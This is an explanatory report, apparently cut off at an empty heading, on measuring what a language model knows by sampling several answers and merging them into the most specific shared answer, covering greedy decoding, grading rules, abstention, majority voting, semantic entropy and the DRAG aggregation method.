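# Measuring what a language model knows by merging its sampled answers into the most specific one they share

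## Why one answer is a poor measure of what a model knows

People use large language models heavily to answer factual questions, but the same model often gives different answers to the same question. In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) report asking ChatGPT 3.5 "When was Mark Bils born?" in December 2023. The replies included March 22, May 19 and August 15, all in 1958. Bils, a professor at the University of Rochester, was born on December 1, 1958, so these three replies gave the right year but the wrong month and day.

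A reader can check whether the year in a single reply is right, but cannot tell whether the model would give that year again, and three replies provide some evidence of that. In the same paper, Yona and colleagues proposed Decoding with Response Aggregation (DRAG), which collects several answers and returns the most specific one that all of them support, here "1958", or "I don't know" if they share nothing meaningful. How much more this merged answer reveals about a model's knowledge depends partly on how little a single answer reveals.

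### Where the different dates come from

Models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the model computes a score for every token that could come next, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which controls how varied the samples are. Drawing a token at random according to these probabilities, and repeating until the answer is complete, produces one sample. Suppose only two tokens are possible, "March" with a score of 2 and "May" with a score of 1. "March" has a 73% chance at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5, and 62% at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches 100%. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) identifies this limit with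 greedy search, or greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step.

Greedy decoding gives one repeatable answer, which is convenient for testing, but that answer may not be the one with the highest overall probability under the model. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection to the common practice of judging a model's knowledge by one predicted answer, and adds that rewording the question can also change the output. To see how greedy decoding can miss the most probable answer, suppose a model asked for a date gives "March" 40% and "December" 30%. After "March", the probability is spread evenly over 31 days, so each March date has about 1.3%. After "December", nine tenths of the probability goes to "1", so December 1 has 27%. Greedy decoding still writes "March", because it selects the most probable month before it gets to the day.

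In *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared greedy decoding with sampling. They note that most evaluations use a single output per example, mainly to save computation. On grade-school mathematics problems, the small open model Qwen2-7B-Instruct scored 83.5% with greedy decoding and averaged 72.0% over 128 samples. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored lower with greedy decoding (47.8%) than it averaged over samples (50.7%). On one of the mathematics problems, the greedy answer was correct while 89% of the samples were wrong. Its reasoning was faulty, though, because it found the number of karate classes by subtracting a price of 6 dollars from 10. This problem tests arithmetic rather than recall of a fact, but it shows that a single answer can overstate a model's ability as well as understate it.

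Outside testers have lost some control over how answers are sampled. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists the sampling settings as removed for that model, and a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, quotes an error message rejecting the temperature setting. A tester can still ask such a model the same question many times, but must accept however much variety the provider has built in.

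### What the usual test gives credit for

Granularity is how specific an answer is. A day is finer than a year, and a city is finer than a country. A finer answer implies less specific, or coarser, ones. Anyone born on December 1, 1958 was born in 1958, so replies that contradict one another about the day can still agree about the year. In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, Ellinger and Groh (2026) give the example of replies that propose different birthdays for Einstein, all in 1879.

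Tests of factual knowledge normally use closed-book questions, which the model must answer from what it learned in training, without looking anything up. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 such questions, one of which asks for the day, month and year in which the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim was born. The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 55.3% correctly without tools. With tools, performance was close to perfect, so a test that allowed searching would mostly measure the search.

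The tester then compares the reply with a reference answer, usually one at the finest level available. Older grading methods match words. Under exact match, the false date "March 22, 1958" and the true year "1958" both score zero against the reference "December 1, 1958". A softer measure, token F1, balances the share of the reply's words that appear in the reference against the share of the reference's words that appear in the reply. It gives the false date 0.33 and the true year only 0.5. Yona and colleagues cite human evaluations in which differences in granularity explain roughly 10–15% of the disagreements between word matching and human graders.

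Newer tests use a second language model as the grader, but most still have no suitable grade for a true but coarse answer. SimpleQA, which Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, grades answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A reply that omits part of the reference without contradicting it counts as not attempted, so "1958" gets the same grade as "I don't know" when the reference is a more specific date.

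This grading is defensible, because someone who wants the day and gets only the year has not had an answer. SimpleQA's question writers had to specify the level of detail, asking "what year" or "what date" rather than "when". People give incomplete answers too. When a third person answered 1,000 of the questions as a check, Wei and colleagues counted 41 answers as truly incorrect, and seven of those were incomplete, such as a year where the question wanted the month as well. But a reply can fail to give what the question asked for even when the model knows the year. The Bils question also asks only "when", so it does not specify a level of detail.

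Other tests handle coarse answers in slightly different ways:

- Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, have a separate label, "partially correct", for accurate answers at the wrong level of detail, such as "25" where the reference is 24.8. In their main index a correct answer adds a point and a wrong one subtracts a point. A partially correct one earns zero, exactly like an abstention.
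- Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, also label answers that are right at another granularity, then leave them out of the score. Together with other ungradable replies these made up less than 5% of the total.
- *Cortex* (2026) groups insufficiently specific answers with refusals. Its printed grading prompt also lists "incomplete" answers under incorrect, so a bare year could plausibly fall in either class.

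The grading rule affects which answer is worth giving. Suppose a model has learned only that someone was born in 1958. Under exact match, a random day in 1958 has a 1 in 365 chance of full marks, while "1958" and "I don't know" always score zero, so the guess is the best reply. If the rule subtracts a point for an error, the guess has an expected score of about −0.99, which is worse than the other two replies, but those two still tie. The penalty therefore discourages guessing a date but doesn't distinguish a model that has learned the year from one that has learned nothing about the date.

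In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that developers who optimise models for tests with right-or-wrong scoring may encourage this kind of guessing, including bluffs like "September 30" instead of "Sometime in autumn". To explain ChatGPT's three dates, Yona and colleagues had conjectured that the model favours formats common in its training text, such as a full date, over accuracy. Both explanations could be true, and the Bils replies alone are not enough to choose between them.

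### Three verdicts on the same replies

A tester would be right to mark any one of the three dates wrong. That mark estimates how the model would do on a test that takes one full date per question, but it gives no information about what the other replies would have been.

The scattered days and months support a verdict of "does not know" on Bils's exact birthday, but a second case shows the weakness of that verdict. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for the first author's birthday as a day and month, to be given only if known. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The dates share no month, and the true one is in autumn, so "does not know" seems exactly right. Recording the same verdict for Bils makes the two cases look identical, although the model repeatedly gave the correct year for Bils.

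Crediting the year measures the finest level at which the replies agree and the reference confirms them. Those are separate conditions. The samples can establish agreement, but only an outside source can establish truth, because a model may repeat a falsehood with perfect consistency, and Ellinger and Groh keep the two apart for this reason. Had Bils been born in 1957, the same three replies would have merged into the same "1958", and it would have been wrong. (Majority voting, which returns the most frequent sample, has no winner among these three, since each date occurs once.)

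Giving credit for coarse answers also rewards more lucky guesses. Yona and colleagues point out that a model could guess "Russia" as a birthplace from a Russian-sounding name, but would be much less likely to guess the city correctly. A year of birth seems clearly harder to guess than a country, but a decade may not be.

None of the three verdicts explains why the model didn't give the exact date. The model may not have stored it, or may have stored it but failed to retrieve it. Calderon and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases by sampling eight answers per question at temperature 1, using both ordinary questions and prompts that recreated the passage where the fact originally appeared. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could supply 95–98% of the facts when prompted with the recreated passage, but failed to recall 25–33% of them when asked in ordinary ways without reasoning first. So even "does not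 know the date" means only "did not produce the date when asked like this", and formal definitions of knowledge differ on how much that failure should count.

### Abstention and selective accuracy

A model abstains when it answers "I don't know" (IDK). Its accuracy can then reasonably be calculated in two ways. Suppose a model faces 100 questions, abstains on 20, answers 60 correctly and gets the other 20 wrong. Its overall accuracy is 60 out of 100, or 60%. Its selective accuracy, which counts only the questions it attempted, is 60 out of 80, or 75%.

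Either number can mislead when it stands alone. A model that abstained on 99 questions and got the last one right would have a selective accuracy of 100%. The results of Haas and colleagues contain a real reversal of this kind:

| Model | Questions attempted | Overall accuracy | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.0% | 34.4% | 35.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35.5% | 19.2% | 54.1% |

GPT-4o produced more correct answers, but Claude Opus 4 was right more often when it answered. Neither measure shows which model knows more, because Claude Opus 4 may have withheld answers it could have given, and some of GPT-4o's correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

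Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, recommend tracking both measures. They simulated a model with a 25% error rate whose confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as published methods do. Reducing the error rate to 5% required discarding 52% of the correct answers.

Coarser answers can recover part of that loss. In the example of 100 questions, the model's samples might have agreed on the right year for 10 of the 20 abstentions. If the model gave those years, it would attempt 90 questions and be right at some level of precision on 70. Overall accuracy would rise to 70% and selective accuracy to about 78%, provided the grader accepts a year. Some of the 20 errors may also be Bils cases, with a correct year inside a false date, which neither measure of accuracy would show.

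### A better reply and a better measurement

A merged answer can serve as a reply to a user. "1958" is better than a false date and tells the user more than "I don't know". It is also clearer than a hedge such as "probably March 10, 1879", which, as Ellinger and Groh observe, doesn't show whether the day, the month or the year is in doubt. The user needs a reply that is true and specific enough for the purpose. Someone filling in a form needs the full date and would do better with a search engine. If "1958" was a lucky guess, the user would be no worse off.

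A tester can also use the merged answer to measure what the model knows, and the rest of this report is mainly about that use. For this purpose, a lucky guess is a measurement error, and letting the model use a search engine would invalidate the result. The tester also needs to know the number of samples and the temperature, because the merged answer can change even when the model hasn't. One more sample dated 1957, for example, would have turned "1958" into something like "the late 1950s".

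## Majority voting and what agreement between samples shows

The simplest way to combine several samples is to return the most frequent answer. Researchers have tested this method far more than aggregation, and Yona and colleagues used it as a baseline for DRAG. Voting and aggregation both assume that an answer deserves more trust when the model keeps giving it, so results from voting are good evidence about when that assumption holds.

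### How self-consistency works

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed majority voting for problems that take several steps to solve. Their procedure runs as follows:

1. Prompt the model with a few worked examples that show their reasoning, so that it writes out its own reasoning before it answers (chain-of-thought prompting).
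2. Draw many samples instead of one greedy answer.
3. Extract the final answer from each sample, ignore the reasoning, and return the answer that occurs most often.

If the $m$ samples end in the answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$, the method returns

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

where $\mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$ equals 1 if sample $i$ gave the answer $a$ and 0 otherwise. The sum is just the number of votes for $a$.

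In one of Wang and colleagues' test problems, Henry rides 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model has to find the distance between the stops. Greedy decoding subtracted 20 from 60 and gave 40. Two sampled solutions reached the correct answer, 25, by different routes, so 25 would win a majority vote among those three answers. They expected this pattern in general, because correct solutions should agree on the answer more often than incorrect ones.

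With 40 samples per problem, voting raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Giving more weight to samples to which the model assigned higher probability did no better (74.1% at best). *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (Oh and Lee, 2025) reports that Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model, scores 92.8% on the same benchmark with a single sample and 94.5% with a vote over ten.

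### What the vote converges on

For a given question and temperature, a model has some probability of ending on each possible answer, whatever reasoning it takes to get there. Drawing samples is like polling that distribution. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation*, write the share of votes for an answer $y$ to a question $x$ as an estimate of its probability:

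$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}(y_i = y) \;\to\; p(y \mid x) \quad \text{as } n \to \infty$$

As the number of samples grows, the vote therefore converges on the model's most probable answer. Li and colleagues call $p(y \mid x)$ the "true answer distribution", but it describes only how likely the model is to give each answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

Convergence can correct a weakness of greedy decoding. In the earlier made-up example, greedy decoding began with "March" and missed the more probable December 1. A large enough vote would return December 1, provided that no other date was more probable.

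Majority voting can also reduce accuracy. Suppose a model gives the right year 40% of the time and the same wrong year 60% of the time. A vote over five samples is right about 32% of the time, and a vote over 101 samples about 2%. Accuracy falls because a larger vote more reliably picks the answer the model gives most often, which here is wrong.

The vote needs more samples when the top two answers are closer. Li and colleagues derive a rough test in which the leading answer is probably the one the model would give most often over many samples if its lead, as a share of all votes, exceeds $1.16/\sqrt{n}$. This threshold is about 37 percentage points with 10 samples and 18 with 40. The test is somewhat lenient because it treats the two vote counts as independent, even though a vote for one answer is a vote that the other did not get.

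Temperature also matters, because it changes the distribution the answers are sampled from. On mathematics problems, Li and colleagues found that higher temperatures made single samples less accurate but the converged vote more accurate, with the best results often near a temperature of 1. The vote also needed more samples to converge at higher temperatures.

### Counting answers written in words

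A vote requires a rule for deciding when two answers are the same. This is easy for numbers, and Wang and colleagues limited their method to problems with a fixed set of possible answers. In free text, "March 22, 1958" and "22 March 1958" are different strings and would split the vote.

The simplest remedy is to normalise the strings with a program that converts the text to lower case, removes punctuation and rewrites every date in one format. Telling the model where to put its final answer also helps, and Oh and Lee had their models put it in a marked box. But normalising won't show that "Peking" and "Beijing" are the same city.

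A more thorough remedy is to group answers by meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, did this to find answers that a model is making up. As *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes the procedure, two answers belong together only if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true the other must be. A program takes the samples one at a time, adds each to an existing group if it passes this two-way test against a member, and otherwise starts a new group. The semantic entropy then measures how widely the samples spread over the groups. In the simple version that *HalluScan* (2026) uses, $p_k$ is the share of samples in group $k$ out of $M$ groups, and

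$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{M} p_k \log p_k$$

Ten samples that all have the same meaning have an entropy of 0. If they split eight, one and one among three meanings, the entropy is 0.64, and if all ten differ in meaning, it is 2.30.

The three dates that ChatGPT gave for Mark Bils form three groups, with an entropy of 1.10, the highest possible for three samples. DeepSeek-V3's three guesses at Kalai's birthday, which didn't share a month, also score 1.10. The two-way test cannot distinguish these cases because it ignores one-way entailment, which aggregation relies on. For example, "March 22, 1958" entails "1958", but "1958" does not entail "March 22, 1958", so the test treats them as different answers.

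The grouping is also sometimes wrong. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared the groups produced by three automatic methods with a human rater's groups. The methods scored between 0.60 and 0.89 on measures where 1 is a perfect match.

A third option is to have a language model compare the answers. In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) put all the samples into one prompt and asked the model to select the most consistent one. This can work even when no two answers match. When every sample was a different list of names, the model picked the list whose names recurred most often in the others. With eight samples, PaLM 2-L scored 90.2% on GSM8K using this method and 90.4% using ordinary voting. On TruthfulQA, whose open-ended answers ordinary voting can't handle, the method raised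 the share of truthful answers from 62.1% with greedy decoding to 67.7%. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell when the number of samples rose to 16, which Chen and colleagues attribute partly to the model's imperfect counting.

Oh and Lee found a more serious problem with the counting. Universal self-consistency is convenient for long answers, but on short trivia questions it returned the most frequent of ten sampled answers only slightly more often than picking a sample at random would have. With Llama-3.1-8B it did so 76.8% of the time, compared with 74.9% for random picking. With the larger Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 93.0% and 91.7%.

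Under all of these counting rules, the winner is still one of the samples, even when every sample is wrong.

### Voting on factual recall

Most research on voting uses mathematics, where the model works out an answer. Recalling a fact is different, because there may be no chain of steps to check. Oh and Lee included TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, among their benchmarks, and varied the number of samples. Their prompts contained examples with reasoning, so the models could write a little before answering. Ordinary majority voting gave these accuracies:

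| Samples | TriviaQA | GSM8K | MATH (competition problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70.9% | 86.3% | 32.8% |
| 10 | 72.9% | 87.0% | 35.8% |
| 20 | 73.1% | 89.6% | 38.3% |

Going from 10 samples to 20 added 0.2 points on trivia, less than the variation between repeated runs in their main experiment. It added about 2.5 points on each mathematics set. For recall, then, the majority answer seems to settle early, and more samples won't fix most of the remaining errors.

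The gain over a single sample varied a lot between models. On TriviaQA, a majority vote over ten samples raised Llama-3.1-8B from 62.4% to 72.7% and Qwen3-8B from 48.1% to 56.1%, but Llama-3.3-70B only from 85.2% to 86.3%. Wang and colleagues had earlier found that voting raised PaLM-540B, without access to documents, from 28.9% to 33.8% on HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts.

When a vote fails, the right answer may have been outvoted, or it may never have come up. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, separated these cases on 150 competition mathematics questions, with 16 samples from each of three reasoning models. The vote was right 78.4% of the time, and the right answer was somewhere among the samples 87.7% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the samples included the right answer only 43% of the time, so no method that selects a sample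 could have corrected the rest. None of the Bils replies contains the right date, so selecting one of them would fail too. An aggregator can still return something true, such as "1958", because its answer doesn't have to be one of the samples.

### Vote share as confidence and as a reason to abstain

The share of samples that give the most common answer can serve as a confidence score. If eight of ten samples agree, the score is 80%. Wang and colleagues found that this share was strongly correlated with accuracy on GSM8K, and suggested treating a low share as a sign that the model lacks the knowledge to answer.

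A confidence score is well calibrated if answers with a score of 80% are right about 80% of the time. To measure this, a tester sorts the questions into bands by score, finds the gap between average score and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, weighting each band by its number of questions. Using Llama-3.1-8B's vote share as the score, Oh and Lee report an average gap of 4.4 percentage points on TriviaQA and 7.6 on MATH. The vote share was therefore quite well calibrated on ordinary trivia.

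Majority voting becomes an abstention rule once the tester sets a quorum, the share of samples that must support an answer before the method returns it. With ten samples and a quorum of 70%, at least seven must match, or the method replies "I don't know". Raising the quorum makes the method attempt fewer questions and, if agreement is a sign of correctness, raises its selective accuracy, the accuracy on the questions it attempts. Ten samples give only a rough estimate of agreement. If a model gives an answer 70% of the time, the measured share has a standard deviation of about 14 points, so some questions will fall on the wrong side of the quorum by chance.

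The bigger problem for measuring knowledge is that the share of samples that agree depends on what counts as the same answer. For Bils, the three replies each give a different full date, so a 70% quorum leads to abstention. The replies all give the same year, so they would be unanimous if votes were counted by year.

### When the samples agree on an error

Everything above works best if a model's wrong answers differ between samples, but sometimes the model repeats the same one. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for questions on which a model's greedy answer was wrong and all 15 further samples, drawn at temperature 0.5, repeated it. They call these self-consistent errors. Across nine Qwen and Llama models tested on TriviaQA and science questions, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or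 slightly more.

Tan and colleagues then tested whether semantic entropy could tell wrong answers from right ones. Their score is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, the score was 0.92 when the wrong answers varied and 0.52 when they were self-consistent. The gap is partly due to how they defined the second group, which they selected for its agreement. But the result does show that semantic entropy almost completely fails to detect self-consistent errors. Farquhar and colleagues had limited semantic entropy to arbitrary errors, which excludes an error that a model repeats 15 times.

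Comparing models can reveal some self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. A tester measuring what one model knows cannot substitute another model's answers, but can treat disagreement between the two as a warning that the first may be wrong.

#### Voting on hard science questions

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested voting on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, gave at least 64 samples per question at temperature 0.7. For each question, Bahuguna compared the expected accuracy of a single sample with that of a vote over 64.

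Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because a few questions gained as much as 66 or 70 points. Voting converges on a model's most frequent answer. For both models that answer was wrong on most questions, so voting removed the occasional right answer that came from luck or partial knowledge. The 56.6% and 65.7% figures therefore largely reflect that the questions were too hard for the models.

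More troubling is how little the vote share helped. Bahuguna's figures give these counts of correct winners:

| Winner's share of the votes | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 25% to under 50% | 19 of 56 (33.9%) | 24 of 79 (30.4%) |
| 50% to under 75% | 23 of 83 (27.7%) | 28 of 84 (33.3%) |
| 75% to 100% | 31 of 59 (52.5%) | 10 of 35 (28.6%) |

With a quorum of 75%, Qwen would attempt 59 questions and get 52.5% of them right, up from 36.9% overall, but it would lose 42 of its 73 correct answers. Llama would do slightly worse than if it had answered everything, though this is weak evidence because its single-sample accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing. The contrast with the well-calibrated votes on TriviaQA suggests that vote share is most reliable on questions the model can mostly answer anyway.

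Both models are small, but larger models have the same problem. Bahuguna cites Zhang and colleagues (2026), who tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions. The models answered about 90% correctly, but 60% of their errors were highly consistent when the researchers reworded the question.

#### Reasoning makes wrong answers coincide

In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) asked whether reasoning affects how errors scatter. The study collected 74,944 samples, eight per problem, on 1,171 mathematics and multiple-choice problems. Half the samples came from two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, whose reasoning mode can be turned on or off. The weights are the same in both modes, so any difference in results comes from the reasoning.

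For each problem, Althoubi computed the chance that two randomly chosen wrong samples give the same wrong answer. With $n$ wrong samples, of which $n_a$ give the answer $a$, this is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a - 1)}{n(n - 1)}$$

If five samples are wrong, and three of them give the same answer while the other two each give a different one, $C$ is $(3 \times 2)/(5 \times 4)$, or 0.3. The average $C$ rose with reasoning on in all ten comparisons (five benchmarks and two model sizes). For the smaller model, it went from 0.38 to 0.51 on MATH-500 and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning also makes a model err less often, so the two averages cover different problems. Althoubi was able to restrict nine of the comparisons to problems where both modes produced at least two wrong samples, and the average still rose in all nine.

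Althoubi presents this as the missing explanation for Bahuguna's result, but it can't be the whole explanation because Bahuguna's models had no such reasoning mode. Even with reasoning off, wrong answers on GPQA Diamond coincided 65% of the time, compared with 33% for random picks among three wrong options. Reasoning seems to strengthen an existing tendency for wrong answers to coincide.

Voting was still useful. With reasoning on, the share of problems where fewer than half the samples were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%, which left fewer problems where a shared error could win the vote. But weighting the votes by other signs of confidence did not significantly beat a plain vote in any of 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark.

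#### What this means for aggregation

Aggregation protects better than voting against errors that differ between samples, as the Bils replies show, but it doesn't protect against errors that the samples share. If a model gives the same false birthday 95% of the time, ten samples will all give that date in about 60% of trials. The aggregator will then return the false date down to the day, just as it would return the correct date for a birthday the model knows perfectly.

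The level of detail in a merged answer therefore measures how stable the model's answers are. If reasoning makes samples agree on wrong dates, as it does on wrong sums, reasoning models would give more specific merged answers even when those answers are false. This is a conjecture, because Althoubi's benchmarks did not test recall of names and dates.

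## How Decoding with Response Aggregation works

People adapt the detail of an answer to what they know. Yona and colleagues give the example of being asked when someone was born. A person who knows them very well, such as a parent, would give the full date. Someone who knows them only as a celebrity might give a year or a decade, and a stranger would admit to not knowing. Yona and colleagues designed DRAG to make a language model behave like this without retraining it. The method has two stages:

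1. Ask the model the same question $N$ times at a temperature $T$ above zero.
2. Merge the $N$ answers into the most informative answer that is consistent with all of them.

If the samples are $r_1, \dots, r_N$, the output is

$$\hat{r} = \mathrm{Agg}(r_1, \dots, r_N)$$

where $\mathrm{Agg}$ can be any procedure for merging answers. Yona and colleagues use a language model with a special prompt, and call it the aggregator.

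Older methods are special cases of this formula. With $N = 1$ there is nothing to merge, so the output is a single ordinary sample, or the greedy answer if the temperature is close to zero. If $\mathrm{Agg}$ returns the most frequent sample, the method becomes self-consistency, the majority-voting method of Wang and colleagues. A tester can therefore run voting and DRAG on the same samples, and any difference in the results comes from the merging. DRAG needs one extra model call, so 20 samples require 21 calls.

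### The aggregation prompt

The prompt contains a short instruction, two worked examples, and then the real question and its sampled responses. The instruction is to replace the responses with the most specific answer that is "consistent" with every one of them. The aggregator should output IDK if they share nothing "meaningful" that helps to answer the question.

In one worked example, the question is where a person called [X] was born, and the responses are Hamburg, Hamburg, Bonn and Berlin. The correct merged answer is "Germany". "Hamburg" is marked incorrect because it isn't consistent with Berlin or Bonn. A majority vote would have returned Hamburg, so the example shows the aggregator that it shouldn't just pick the most common response. In the other example, the question is when [X] was born, and the responses are February 1, 1937, November 20, 1937 and January 1937. The correct answer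 is "1937", and "November 1937" is incorrect. This example also shows that samples can differ in granularity, since two of the responses are days and one is a month.

Neither example ends in IDK, so only the instruction indicates what counts as "meaningful". The examples also hide the person's name, but the real question includes it. If the aggregator has learned when Mark Bils was born, that knowledge could influence the merge.

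Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) had a similar problem in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*. They also used a language model to summarise sampled answers as a less specific claim, and it often disregarded false answers. To address this, they presented the answers as the beliefs of an error-prone agent instead of as facts. The DRAG prompt doesn't do this. A user would probably be glad if the aggregator ignored false samples, but a tester would then be measuring the aggregator's knowledge as well as the model's.

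Merging answers sometimes requires outside knowledge, even when the aggregator ignores nothing. For example, the name "Hamburg" doesn't show that the city is in Germany. Ellinger and Groh take such facts from Wikidata, a public database, and acknowledge that this assumes a model that names a place also knows its region and country. A merged answer of "Germany" may therefore credit the model with a fact it never stated. Dates are easier, since a simple program can derive March 1879, the 1870s and the nineteenth century from "14 March 1879". A merged answer of "1958" therefore credits the model only with something it wrote.

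### The rule as a tree

The prompt leaves a lot to the aggregator's judgement. A more exact version of the rule arranges the possible answers in a tree, with the most specific answers at the bottom and more general ones above them. Each node stands for the set of most specific answers below it, so "Germany" stands for all the places in Germany, and "Europe" for a larger set that includes them.

Suppose sample $i$ corresponds to the node $v_i$. Aggregation then returns

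$$\hat{v} = \text{the smallest node } v \text{ such that } v_i \subseteq v \text{ for every } i$$

Computer scientists call this node the lowest common ancestor. For the samples "Clapham", "London" and "Leeds", it is "England". Any set of samples in a tree has exactly one. If two nodes both contain Clapham, one must contain the other, so all the nodes that contain every sample lie on a single line up to the top.

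The top node, or root, contains every possible answer and so rules nothing out. Jiang and colleagues describe this using possible worlds, an idea from philosophy. A claim commits the speaker to the actual world being in a certain set of possible worlds. A more precise claim commits the speaker to a smaller set, and abstaining commits the speaker only to the set of all possible worlds. "I don't know" is therefore the least specific answer, and the rule needs no separate clause for it.

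The merged answer doesn't depend on how many times each answer occurs. Nineteen Hamburgs and one Berlin merge into Germany, and so do ten of each. Adding another sample either leaves the merged answer unchanged or makes it less specific.

Logicians worked on the same problem long before language models. Description logics are formal languages for defining concepts and working out which concepts include which others. As the survey *Anti-unification and Generalization* (2023) defines it, a description $D$ is the least common subsumer of $C_1$ and $C_2$ if it meets two conditions:

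- $D$ includes both $C_1$ and $C_2$.
- Any other description that includes both of them also includes $D$.

The second condition makes $D$ the most specific. Küsters and Borgida (2011) mention in *What's in an Attribute?* that the operation can be used to build a knowledge base from typical examples, by computing the most specific description that covers them all. They also show that in some of these languages a least common subsumer may not exist. One always exists in a tree, but real answers don't always form a tree.

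### Two meanings of "consistent"

The word "consistent" in the prompt is ambiguous. Suppose a model is asked where someone was born and answers "London" once and "England" once. If the merged answer only has to be compatible with each sample, "London" qualifies, because anyone born in London was born in England. But "Clapham", a part of London that neither sample mentions, also qualifies. A tester who used compatibility would have to forbid details that appear in none of the samples.

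The alternative, which the tree rule above uses, is to require that each sample imply the merged answer. This gives "England", because "England" does not imply "London".

The explanations in the prompt also fit implication, because the reason given for each merged answer is that all the responses are cities in Germany, or dates in 1937. The merged answers themselves fit both implication and compatibility. With invented details forbidden, the two meanings give different results only when one sample is less specific than the answer the others share. If the date example had contained "the 1930s" instead of "January 1937", compatibility would have given 1937, but implication would have given the 1930s. An aggregator that follows the prompt could reasonably return either "London" or "England" in the first case.

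Implication is the more cautious choice for measuring knowledge, but it can understate what the model knows. If nineteen sampled answers are "London" and one is "England", the merged answer is "England". A single "I don't know" would make it IDK. The model may know that the person was born in London and have written "England" once because it read the question as asking for a country.

A single sample can also contradict itself. Ellinger and Groh give the example of a reply that places a birth in North Rhine-Westphalia and then, "more precisely", in Munich, which is in Bavaria. When they prepared training data, they merged the two places in the same way and counted the reply as "Germany".

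### Answers that don't fit a tree

#### "Berlin or Bonn"

"Berlin" and "Bonn" both imply "Germany", but they also both imply the more specific answer "Berlin or Bonn", which leaves only two cities. Ellinger and Groh estimate that knowing the country typically leaves 32 of the 1,092 cities in their data on births and deaths.

If the aggregator could always use "or", it would just return a list of the samples. Küsters and Borgida note the same thing about description logics. If the language has "or", the least common subsumer is just the given concepts joined by "or", which is of no real interest. Otherwise, it is the best available approximation to that list.

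"Most specific" therefore means most specific within some vocabulary, and DRAG lets the aggregator choose that vocabulary. Forbidding "or" doesn't fully determine it. For example, an aggregator could merge Hamburg and Berlin into "one of Germany's two largest cities". That answer follows the instruction better than "Germany" does, but it would be strange to conclude that the model knows this about someone's birthplace.

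Sometimes a short list is much more useful than a single node. Mortier, Javanmardi and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction in Hierarchical Classification with Constrained Representation Complexity*, measure the complexity of a set of answers by the fewest nodes needed to describe it. "Germany" needs one node and "Berlin or Bonn" needs two. They applied their method to a program that identifies plants from photographs. For a picture of *Lotus corniculatus*, a wild flower, it returned all 1,000 species when limited to one node, but only three similar-looking species, including the right one, when allowed up to three nodes.

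The one-node rule would lose just as much information if a model's sampled answers were split between Paris in France and Paris in Texas. The lowest node containing both is the whole world, so the merged answer would be IDK even though the samples had narrowed the birthplace to two cities. Ellinger and Groh's scoring doesn't solve this problem either, because they treat "either A or B" replies as impossible to evaluate, though they acknowledge that such replies can contain useful partial information.

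#### Dates near a boundary

In a tree of calendar dates, December 31, 1959 and January 1, 1960 merge into "the twentieth century" because they share no month, year or decade, even though they are only one day apart. January 1, 1958 and December 31, 1958 are almost a year apart but merge into "1958". The granularity of a merged date is therefore only a rough guide to how far apart the samples were. A program restricted to the tree can't avoid this problem, but a language model acting as aggregator could write "around New Year 1960".

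#### Properties in no particular order

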